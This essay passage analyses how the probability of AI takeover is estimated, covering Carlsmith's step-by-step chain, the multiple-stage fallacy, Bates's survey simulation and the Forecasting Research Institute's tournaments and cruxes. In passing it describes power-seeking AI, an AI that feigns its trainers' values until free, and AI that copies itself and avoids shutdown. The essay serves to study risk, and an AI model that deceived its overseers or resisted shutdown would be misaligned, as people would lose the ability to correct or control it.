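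A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can estimate how much energy would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and no comparable theory covers either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the published probabilities are guesses, which differ by orders of magnitude between forecasters.

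The two authors argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine forecaster F, who always gives the true probability of an event, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only 1% of events, and by very little. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01². With the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it is of the order of 0.01³. Telling such a small advantage from luck would take about a hundred million forecasts with the first score, or a trillion with the second.

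This is a weakness of average scores more than of track records. We can detect G's exaggeration by examining only the events to which G gave 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about 10 in every 2,000 will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 20. But we still wouldn't know whether G also exaggerates the risk from AI, because skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over. This leaves unanswered Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection that nothing is similar enough to AI takeover.

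They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these numbers, because a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would be helpful even if the risk were negligible.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode released a week after the essay, accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. This is unfair, since they agree that a unique event can have a probability and object only that these particular probabilities have little support. Aryeh Englander makes a better criticism in a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil: uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development would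 probably *increase* the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities for long-range and unprecedented events. She discloses that she works for the forecasting website Metaculus. She argues that people make claims about the future all the time, and that they are easier to hold to account when they give a number. She thinks the exact figures matter less for policymakers than the early signs of catastrophe that forecasters identify while producing them.

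Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure of 5% is not itself evidence of anything. But a government that leaves AI development alone is also acting on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. One can accept this principle of government and still think the risk is high.

### Multiplying the steps

The best-known attempt to divide the problem into steps is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He gave each of six steps a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

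| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, very capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, of the order of a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
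| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find an explanation of which steps had changed. Small changes are enough to double the total. If the two 65% figures become 75%, the 80% becomes 92% and the two 40% figures become 46%, the product is 10.4%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these steps, so the total is uncertain by at least a factor of two even for someone who accepts the argument's structure.

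Bentham's Bulldog produced a similar chain when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He lists five things that could save humanity and estimates the chance that each fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed:

| What could prevent a takeover | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
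| Ordinary training, in which people reward good behaviour, makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods that make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| An AI's failed attempt at something terrible leads people to shut such systems down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the last column gives 2.6%. He finds this alarmingly high, but it is far below the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Anyone who accepts the five stages needs a very high probability of failure at each one to get close to their view, since even 90% at each stage gives only 59% overall.

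Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied at length. He objected, among other things, that the chain treats a possible ban as a reason for optimism. The first and fourth stages both include people deciding to stop. If a government concluded from the 2.6% that it need not be ready to stop anything, the fourth stage would no longer protect anyone, and the chain without that stage gives 6.5%. More generally, a takeover estimate means little until we know what precautions it assumes. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, astronomers can work out the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

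### Missing routes and linked steps

Harms's main charge is that Bentham's Bulldog commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who commit it don't raise their later probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages happened. They also forget that an outcome can happen in more than one way, and they give middling probabilities to stages they know little about, so anything looks improbable with enough stages.

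Yudkowsky's example was a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the six chances were plainly linked. A candidate who has survived the first three has shown that he is popular, so his chance at the fourth should be well above a half. Harms quotes Bentham's Bulldog as replying that his own case is different because, even if AI has got past the first four safeguards, it is far from certain that it can kill everyone.

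The rule for two linked steps is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The mistake is to use P(B) instead of P(B given A). If A and B each have a probability of 50%, the probability of both is 25% when they are independent and 50% when they always occur together. The second and third stages of Bentham's Bulldog's chain may be dependent. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, that suggests the problem is harder than he thought, so better methods should have less chance of working. He gives both ordinary training and better methods a 70% chance of working. If he lowered the chance for better methods to 40%, his total would double to 5.2%.

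Harms also names several routes to disaster that the chain leaves out. Someone could use an obedient AI to kill or conquer. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were safe. People could gradually lose control by handing over more decisions to keep up with competitors. Bentham's Bulldog considers misuse elsewhere in his review and gives about 8% to catastrophes other than a takeover by misaligned AI, so his own figures put about three quarters of the danger from AI outside the chain.

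A chain of probabilities can also overstate the risk. Harms invents one in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about 2093 might consider 99% a modest estimate of the chance of surviving that year. But 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times is 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies. Whoever chooses the stages decides which outcome depends on every stage succeeding, and middling guesses then make that outcome look unlikely.

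Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have proposed a chain with four safeguards. Either a technical barrier stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people ban such AI, or its goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how far this can move without any new information about AI:

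| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards at 50% each | 6.25% |
| Half the ways of overseeing AI need a well-behaved AI to do the work | 9.4% |
| A third need a well-behaved AI and another third need a ban | 10.4% |
| There is a fifth safeguard that nobody has thought of, also at 50% | 3.1% |
| There are four such unknown safeguards | 0.39% |

In the second row, half the methods of oversight become useless if AI turns out to have harmful goals, so oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%. In the third row, oversight has about a 17% chance of working. Both links increase the danger, and unknown safeguards reduce it. The highest figure is 27 times the lowest. When people say 50% because they have no idea, the result depends on how finely they divide the possibilities, much as the result of Laplace's rule depends on the list of technologies.

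Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. In a scenario Grossi imagines, a frightening incident leads governments to cut off funding for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, more slowly and largely by improving itself. Researchers would then know less about how to control it than if their work had continued. The chance that oversight works therefore depends on whether anyone has tried to impose a ban, so a single number can't represent it.

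### One planet or many

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that uncertainty about the factors of the Drake equation makes an empty galaxy far more likely, and they illustrated this with an invented galaxy with nine factors. The same effect does not occur for a chain of steps towards AI takeover, although it is also a product of uncertain factors, because the Drake equation covers billions of planets and AI takeover concerns only one.

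Suppose that an event needs *k* steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, and that we are unsure of each. The probability we should give the event is the average of the product over everything we think possible. If the factors are independent, so that learning one tells us nothing about the others, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

P(event) = E[p₁p₂…pₖ] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[pₖ]

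As before, E stands for the average. Making the factors more uncertain does not change the probability, as long as their averages stay the same.

Now suppose that the event could happen separately at *m* sites that share the same unknown factors, and let *p* be their product. The chance that it happens nowhere is

P(nowhere) = E[(1 − p)ᵐ] ≥ (1 − E[p])ᵐ

The inequality holds because the curve (1 − *p*)ᵐ bends upwards, so low values of *p* raise the average more than high values equally far from the mean lower it. Low values of *N* had the same effect on the probability of an empty galaxy.

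Two factors are enough to show the difference. Each has an average of 0.1 in both columns:

| | Both factors are known to be 0.1 | Each is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| One site: the event happens | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 sites: it happens nowhere | 0.004% | 30% |

With 1,000 sites, uncertainty makes an empty result about 7,000 times as likely. With one site it makes no difference.

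The one-site result does depend on the factors being independent. For two factors that rise and fall together, the covariance has to be added:

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂)

If the two factors in the table are either both 0.01 or both 0.19, the probability at a single site rises from 1% to 1.8%. So our uncertainty makes catastrophe more probable if we think that when one step is likely, the others are likely too.

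### The attempt to dissolve AI risk

Bates, who posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 under the name Froolow, did expect the same effect. He asked readers of several online forums to estimate six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming someone had already invented AGI, and received 42 responses. When he averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the averages, he got 18.7%. He then applied Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's method, drawing an answer for each step at random from the responses and multiplying the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and his summary figure was 1.6%. Bates concluded that experts had overestimated the risk by almost an order of magnitude.

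His own data confirm the result for single events. The ordinary average of his 5,000 products was 9.65%. In the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, a commenter asked him to multiply the ordinary averages of the answers to each question instead. He got 9.74%, so the random drawing had made almost no difference to the probability, and he attributed the small gap to missing answers.

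Bates got the 1.6% figure by converting each product into odds, taking the geometric mean (multiply all *n* values together and take the *n*th root) and converting the result back into a probability. Very low values pull this kind of average down sharply. He also used it for the 18.7%, but applied it to the answers before multiplying them instead of to the products afterwards. The order would not have mattered with ordinary averages.

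One critic noticed that 1.6% contradicts the rest of Bates's results. According to his simulation, there is a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total risk. Another critic considered a gamble whose chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, each equally likely. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking, with an average profit of $5. Someone who relied on the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a chance of about 9%, would turn the bet down.

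Bates had a reason to use the geometric mean of odds, since his data began as a survey and some forecasters recommend that method for combining several people's opinions on one question. But he presented the 5,000 products as worlds we might live in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the ordinary average of its probabilities in those worlds. As a summary of opinion, 1.6% also depends heavily on a few people who gave very low answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates removed some of them and the figure rose to about 7%.

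The number of steps also affects the estimate. One commenter thousands of times multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%. The products average 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, so people who knew nothing and answered somewhere in the middle would have produced much the same headline estimate. Another commenter guessed that the same kind of survey, built on a model with many separate routes to catastrophe, would have given much higher figures, which would probably be overestimates.

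Bates thought the average in his essay mattered less than finding out whether we live in a safe world or a dangerous one. He compared the problem to buying a house in an area where some of the wiring is faulty. A buyer might estimate a 10% chance of fire each year. If a builder tells her that houses wired by Smith have a 50% chance and all others 1%, she should find out who wired hers before she pays for expensive insurance. This is good advice whichever average is right.

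But Bates's survey can't show how the danger is distributed across possible worlds. One commenter described two people who both put our chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, which no research could predict. The second thinks it equally likely that making AI safe is very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Only the second could benefit from finding out which world we live in, but Bates's method treats their answers as identical.

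He acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle" if the steps are linked, as they probably are. When he kept each respondent's six answers together instead of mixing them, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He attributed the difference to missing data, but we would also expect it if people who give a high answer to one question tend to give high answers to the others.

Bates also noted that the model allows for only one AGI. With several, the Fermi effect could return. Suppose there are 20 AI systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is 88%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all 20 are harmless, and a 50% chance that each independently has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk from a single system is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 49%. Uncertainty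 about a shared danger can therefore lower the total risk. This does not justify the 1.6% figure, because each respondent was asked about the whole path to catastrophe, not one system among many.

### Which steps people can check

Carlsmith's second step, that people will have strong reasons to build AI that makes and carries out plans, is the easiest to check, because we can see what companies build and what customers buy. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asks what kind of planning people will want. She distinguishes a system that always does whatever best serves its goal, and so has a reason to seize any resource that might help, from one that pursues a goal only in familiar ways. The second kind could run a shop profitably without any tendency to take over the electricity supply.

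Grace describes what we should see if each of her doubts about the case for AI risk is justified. In one version, most demand is for systems that turn an input into an output, such as the text and image generators of 2022, and few systems pursue goals in the world. Companies have since made agents a major product, so that version looks less likely. In another, AI agents are everywhere but rarely do anything shocking, and none tries to control more than its task requires. Every agent in use tests this second version, and an agent that acquired money or computing power nobody meant it to have would be evidence against it.

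Researchers can only partly test how hard it is to make AI safe. They can train a model towards a set of values and measure how closely its behaviour matches them. Grace suspects the gap may be small, since AI learned to draw convincing human faces without anybody listing the features of a face. But she also considers an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its trainers want until it is free to act. Such an AI would pass the same tests, so passing them can't rule out this kind of deception.

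Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagree about what to infer from the behaviour of present models. Bentham's Bulldog considers their friendly behaviour a reason to expect that training will work. Harms lists chatbots that behaved badly, including Microsoft's Sydney and xAI's Grok, and adds that he would not believe present models were aligned even if everything had seemed fine. He can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. Suppose 20% of misaligned models and 2% of aligned ones misbehave noticeably. Seeing misbehaviour then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 10, and seeing none multiplies them by 0.82. But if seeing misbehaviour raises the odds, seeing none must lower them, so a long run of good behaviour should make him at least a little less worried.

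Each serious incident provides some evidence about whether governments and companies would shut down dangerous AI after a near miss. The evidence is indirect, because most incidents will be much less frightening than the one Bentham's Bulldog has in mind. His first stage is harder to settle because, as he told Harms, his 10% covers all time from now into the very distant future. Like any claim that something will never happen, it could be refuted but not confirmed.

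Nobody can safely test whether AI could defeat humanity, because the only direct test is an attempt that succeeds. Researchers can measure some of the abilities it would need, such as breaking into computers or persuading people. A low score would be reassuring about that particular system, but a high score would not show whether those abilities are enough to take control of the world. Carlsmith assigns 95% to his last step, the judgement that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe. People can debate that as well now as later, but it is a question of values that no experiment could settle.

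## What happened when forecasters who disagreed about AI risk were brought together

Estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from almost nothing to near certainty, partly because people choose different reference classes and divide the problem into different steps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, twice had well-informed people who disagreed examine each other's reasons, in a tournament with 169 people in 2022 and a more intensive project with 22 people in 2023. Neither brought the two sides much closer, even though the choices behind their estimates are open to argument. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts, partly to see whether the better forecasters had worried more about AI or less.

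### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or related subjects and 80 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and then revised them. Among other things, they estimated the chances by 2100 of a catastrophe, meaning that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and of extinction, meaning that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

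| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement was probably about how dangerous the world is in general.

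Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Some later blamed the format, in which they argued in written threads with mostly anonymous team-mates. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

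The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The table therefore doesn't show how far AI researchers in general differ from good forecasters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says he had the more modest aim of recording both groups' forecasts, and allows that both might be wrong. He wanted them on record because people who debate policy already rely on forecasts that they seldom state.

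The format in which people are asked for estimates can also change their answers. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could be as large as the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

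Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants had been careful Bayesians. It might not be, because people with different priors stay far apart when the evidence is weak, and four months of discussion produced no new evidence about the year 2100. The paper's second finding is harder to explain this way. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and his co-authors think people look for confirmation more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong.

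### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers therefore offered most of the money for persuading others, forecasting events that might lead towards extinction (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and guessing what other participants would say.

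The last of these is called reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide good forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. If one team's median for some disaster is 1%, a member of the other team who predicted 2% scores better than one who predicted 10%. Forecasters can be scored within days, even on a question about 2100. The organisers hope that forecasters who expect the other team to study the evidence carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same.

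*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that did have answers. Some forecasters were randomly assigned to predict other people's forecasts, and others to predict the events themselves. The two groups were equally accurate about the events, and both did better than a control group.

This result depends on what the forecasters expect of one another. If everyone expects the other team to pick a round number without thinking, each team does best by picking the same number. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want rules that make such guessing, and collusion, unattractive or impractical. But no rule can remove the main weakness they acknowledge in the method, which is that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. The tests on short-range questions do not rule this out for long-range ones,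 where forecasters have never been able to check their answers against outcomes.

In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Some people take this as evidence that the lower figures are more accurate, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation.

People often assume that others think as they do, so those whose own view is close to the median will tend to predict it well. Low estimates were common, so people who gave them would score well whether or not the estimates were right. A commenter on the institute's announcement also noted that Samotsvety, a small forecasting group that had done well in Alexander's annual contests, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

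### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The institute found the 11 "concerned" participants, all experts, through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The participants read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls, which some people in the tournament had wanted.

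The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stays below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, because it excludes a world in which AI permanently rules over billions of living people. One reader of the study objected that extinction was, in his view, perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Nobody could confirm in 2100 that a collapse met the definition, because they could only predict that it would last a million years.

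| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 31 | 80 |
| Median estimate before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median estimate after | 20% | 0.12% |

Six of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments therefore do not account for all of the small fall in the group's estimates.

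Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Alexander had suggested that many people in the 2022 tournament were new to the subject and had too little time to absorb it. But participants in the second project spent 25 to 100 hours on it, and members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

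Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the groups' different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. As with Laplace's rule, the choice of reference class largely determines the estimate before anyone considers evidence about AI itself.

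A forecaster's starting probability also determines which side they think has the burden of proof. To move from 0.1% to 20%, a sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250. The concerned group offered arguments with several logical steps, but the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. The concerned group, in turn, saw no reason to expect an exception to what usually happens when a more intelligent species appears. Each group could therefore reasonably say that the other had not met the burden of proof.

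### How much one question can settle

The participants also looked for cruxes, in this case questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change someone's estimate for 2100. Let *U* be an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and *C* the event that a crux turns out "yes". A consistent person's present estimate is the average of the two estimates they would hold after learning the answer:

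P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for two imaginary cruxes, one for each group, to show what a fairly good one looks like:

| | A concerned participant | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

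A yes would divide the concerned participant's odds of catastrophe by about five, as it might if the question were about a breakthrough in making AI safe. It would multiply the sceptic's odds by about three and a half, although the sceptic's probability estimate would rise by only 2.4 percentage points.

To score a crux, the institute compares it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe happens. A standard logarithmic measure gives results that agree with its figures. If an answer moves someone from *p* to *a*, they have learned

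D(a, p) = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

and the value of the question is the average of *D* over the two answers. For the concerned participant this is 0.029, while the oracle would be worth 0.562, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. For the sceptic the figure is between 9% and 10%. At least half the participants in each group found a real question of roughly this quality.

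Much better cruxes are hard to find, because a good crux has to be both informative and reasonably likely to happen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate this with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of human extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea is far more likely, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the risk of extinction.

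A question that informs both people need not bring them together. Suppose that Ann puts the risk at 25% and Ben puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The crux is whether testers will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI by 2030. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, and would move to 30% if they did and 17.5% if they did not. Ben thinks there is a 20% chance, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. A yes widens the gap to 27 points, since Ann rises by more points than Ben does, and a no narrows it to 17. If we take the average of their two probabilities for a yes, which is 40%, the expected gap is

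0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points

so the question closes an eighth of the gap. It does this only because Ann and Ben expect different answers. If they had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap could not have shrunk at all, since each person's estimate is already the average of where they expect to end up.

One of the study's best real cruxes was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would persuade them more than theory had. The concerned participants would be less worried if nobody found these abilities, because years of progress would have passed without them appearing. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce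 the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, a reduction of about 5%.

That is a small reduction, but it is an average over both answers, and one answer could change a particular person's forecast much more. Several cruxes together might also produce a larger reduction, although the Forecasting Research Institute says it does not know how strongly they are linked. An AI that seeks power is more likely to exist in a world where AI can write and run other AI, so discovering both would count for less than two independent discoveries.

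Most of the other good cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how AI safety research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both. Each group would also learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. The institute's preferred explanation is that people expect their peers to do so only in response to important new information. Waiting for that signal is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, nobody will be the first to respond to the evidence.

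### What the two groups agreed about

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that people would still have to do many unusual tasks long after AI had mastered the common ones.

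The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned 40%, to at least one very bad outcome from AI in that period. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

This agreement is partly due to the question's wording, which covers a longer period and includes milder disasters. A 30% chance spread evenly over a thousand years would put about 2.3% before 2100, which is about 19 times the sceptics' estimate for an existential catastrophe in that period. The sceptics must therefore be worried mostly about later centuries or outcomes short of extinction. Several of them still found their own figures alarming, and one said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

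The agreement also makes the dispute harder to settle. If nothing terrible has happened by 2100, the concerned group may have overestimated the risk, or the risk may have been as high as they thought and the world was lucky. The sceptics' forecast for the following nine centuries will still be untested.

### Which short-range forecasts came true

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the clearest finding is that both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

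| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

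The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But language models improving faster than people expected probably explains all four results, so the combined ratio is likely to be much closer to that of a single result.

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. A general tendency to expect fast technical change would explain why the experts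 did better on AI and worse on green technology.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individuals did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that present trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This rule is an extreme version of the sceptics' starting point, and it predicted the answers to most of the tournament's questions well but the AI results badly.

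For each risk it examined, the institute found a correlation close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. This is what we should expect if people who disagree about 2100 mostly agree about the next few years. A reader of the tournament report pointed out that the participants most and least concerned about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 short-range questions, so the outcomes could provide little evidence for either side over the other.

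Sceptics who underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics in 2025 may also have put the end of human dominance too late, at 2450, and an earlier date would leave less time to prepare. But test scores are very indirect evidence about whether AI will develop dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, or how well governments would respond, and the two groups also disagreed about those questions.

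In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts that it questions repeatedly about AI. Their answers should show sooner whether experts are still underestimating progress, but they have the same limits for predicting catastrophe.

### Accuracy over decades

There is little evidence about how well anyone predicts events decades ahead. Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Some long-range forecasting is therefore possible, at least where change is slow and forecasters have past cases to learn from. AI has changed quickly, and there are no past cases of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence.

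Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect forecasts to become less accurate the further ahead they look, but not to fall to chance by 2040. They present this as a projection and say that nobody knows how fast accuracy will decline. They also cite Tetlock's earlier finding that people make bolder and more theory-driven forecasts when they will not learn the result for a long time. This would apply equally to confident sceptics and confident pessimists.

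The tournament's next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. Forecasters will then have a record over about eight years instead of three, and the institute can test whether the people who did well over the first period also did well over the longer one. The institute says it does not know how much either record should affect estimates for 2100. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, rather than whether a machine can pass a particular test. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1% and experts 9%.

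## How the definition of AGI or superintelligence changes the answer

The tournament's question about Nick Bostrom did not need to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it left the judgment to him. Most forecasts of AGI depend on a written definition, and two people who expect the same machines at the same time can give dates decades apart if they are given different definitions. Surveys of AI researchers show how large this effect can be.

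### Every task and every occupation

Katja Grace has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research project she runs. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gathered answers from 2,778 researchers. They asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 people about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases, respondents had to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them, and ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

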